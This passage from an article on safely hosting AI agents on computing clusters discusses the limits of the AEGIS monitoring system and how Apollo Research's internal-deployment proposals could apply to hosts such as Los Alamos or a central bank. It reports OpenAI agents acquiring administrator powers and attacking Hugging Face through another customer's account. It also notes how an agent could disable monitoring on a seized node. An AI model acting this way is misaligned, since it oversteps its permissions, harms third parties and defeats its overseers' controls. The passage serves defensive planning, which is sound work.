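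Whether AEGIS detects the unauthorised work depends on the profile, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If the chemist's agent may run only two chemistry programs, AEGIS should flag it for starting a language model. But if the chemist needs Python, the profile has to allow it, and a language model running in Python might not break any rule unless it exceeded a limit on data or memory. The host would presumably also have to attach a profile to every job the agent submits, since each has its own job number. AEGIS could not monitor an agent on the chemist's laptop until its jobs reached a compute node.

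AEGIS also assumes that the attacker starts without administrator powers and that the host keeps control of the scheduler and the checker. OpenAI's agents started without such powers too, but then acquired them. An agent that took over a compute node could probably disable the recording program there. The central checker might detect that the reports had stopped, and the host would be sensible to treat missing reports as an alarm.

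### Which rules for AI companies would suit a host?

More than a year before the Hugging Face incident, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed rules for internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos doesn't fit this definition, because the laboratory didn't build it. But the public can't see how either kind of system behaves, so some of the same rules could help there too.

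Of Apollo's proposals, the rules on who may use an advanced model, and under what conditions, would be the best fit for supercomputer centres. These centres already approve people and projects, and could add agents to the process. A centre might give each agent its own account, with access to one project and a small allocation, instead of letting it use the user's login. The usage record would then show which jobs came from the agent. Honest users would have much less to worry about, although a dishonest user could still run an agent under their own name.

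Apollo also wants each company to set up a board and a team to supervise internal deployment, using technical monitoring and human review. A national laboratory could manage this, but a central bank with one modest cluster probably needs only a named person, with a deputy, who can stop an agent at any hour. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the test continue in June needed a clear rule for stopping it more than another committee.

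Testing a model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) is mainly the developer's job. A central bank that uses a model over the internet can't inspect the model's weights and may not see its full reasoning, but it can ask for the developer's test results before letting the model submit jobs. Los Alamos has a copy of o3 and its own experts, so it could do some testing itself. Any host can also follow the other half of Apollo's proposal and control what a model can do, in case the tests missed something.

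Apollo's proposal for sharing safety information needs the biggest change. Under it, companies would share details of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards with selected recipients, such as cleared staff and government agencies. A host needs these details too, and has to tell the developer when something goes wrong. OpenAI can't monitor o3 on the laboratory's closed network, so it would need the laboratory to report an agent's misbehaviour before it could correct the problem in later models.

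The last proposal is to draw up emergency plans with governments. A host would benefit most from practising how to cut off an agent while other people's jobs keep running. A central bank should also know how to produce its forecast without an agent, in case it has to disconnect one the week before an interest rate decision.

Much of this may apply even to a bank whose agent tidies data on a few hundred processor cores. Apollo meant its proposals only for highly advanced systems with broad abilities, but an agent working on a small cluster can be such a system, because the model can run on its developer's computers and send commands to the bank's. OpenAI's agents used another company's customer account as a base for attacking Hugging Face. An agent could use a bank's cluster the same way, even one with few GPUs, unless the bank limits which outside addresses its agents can reach.
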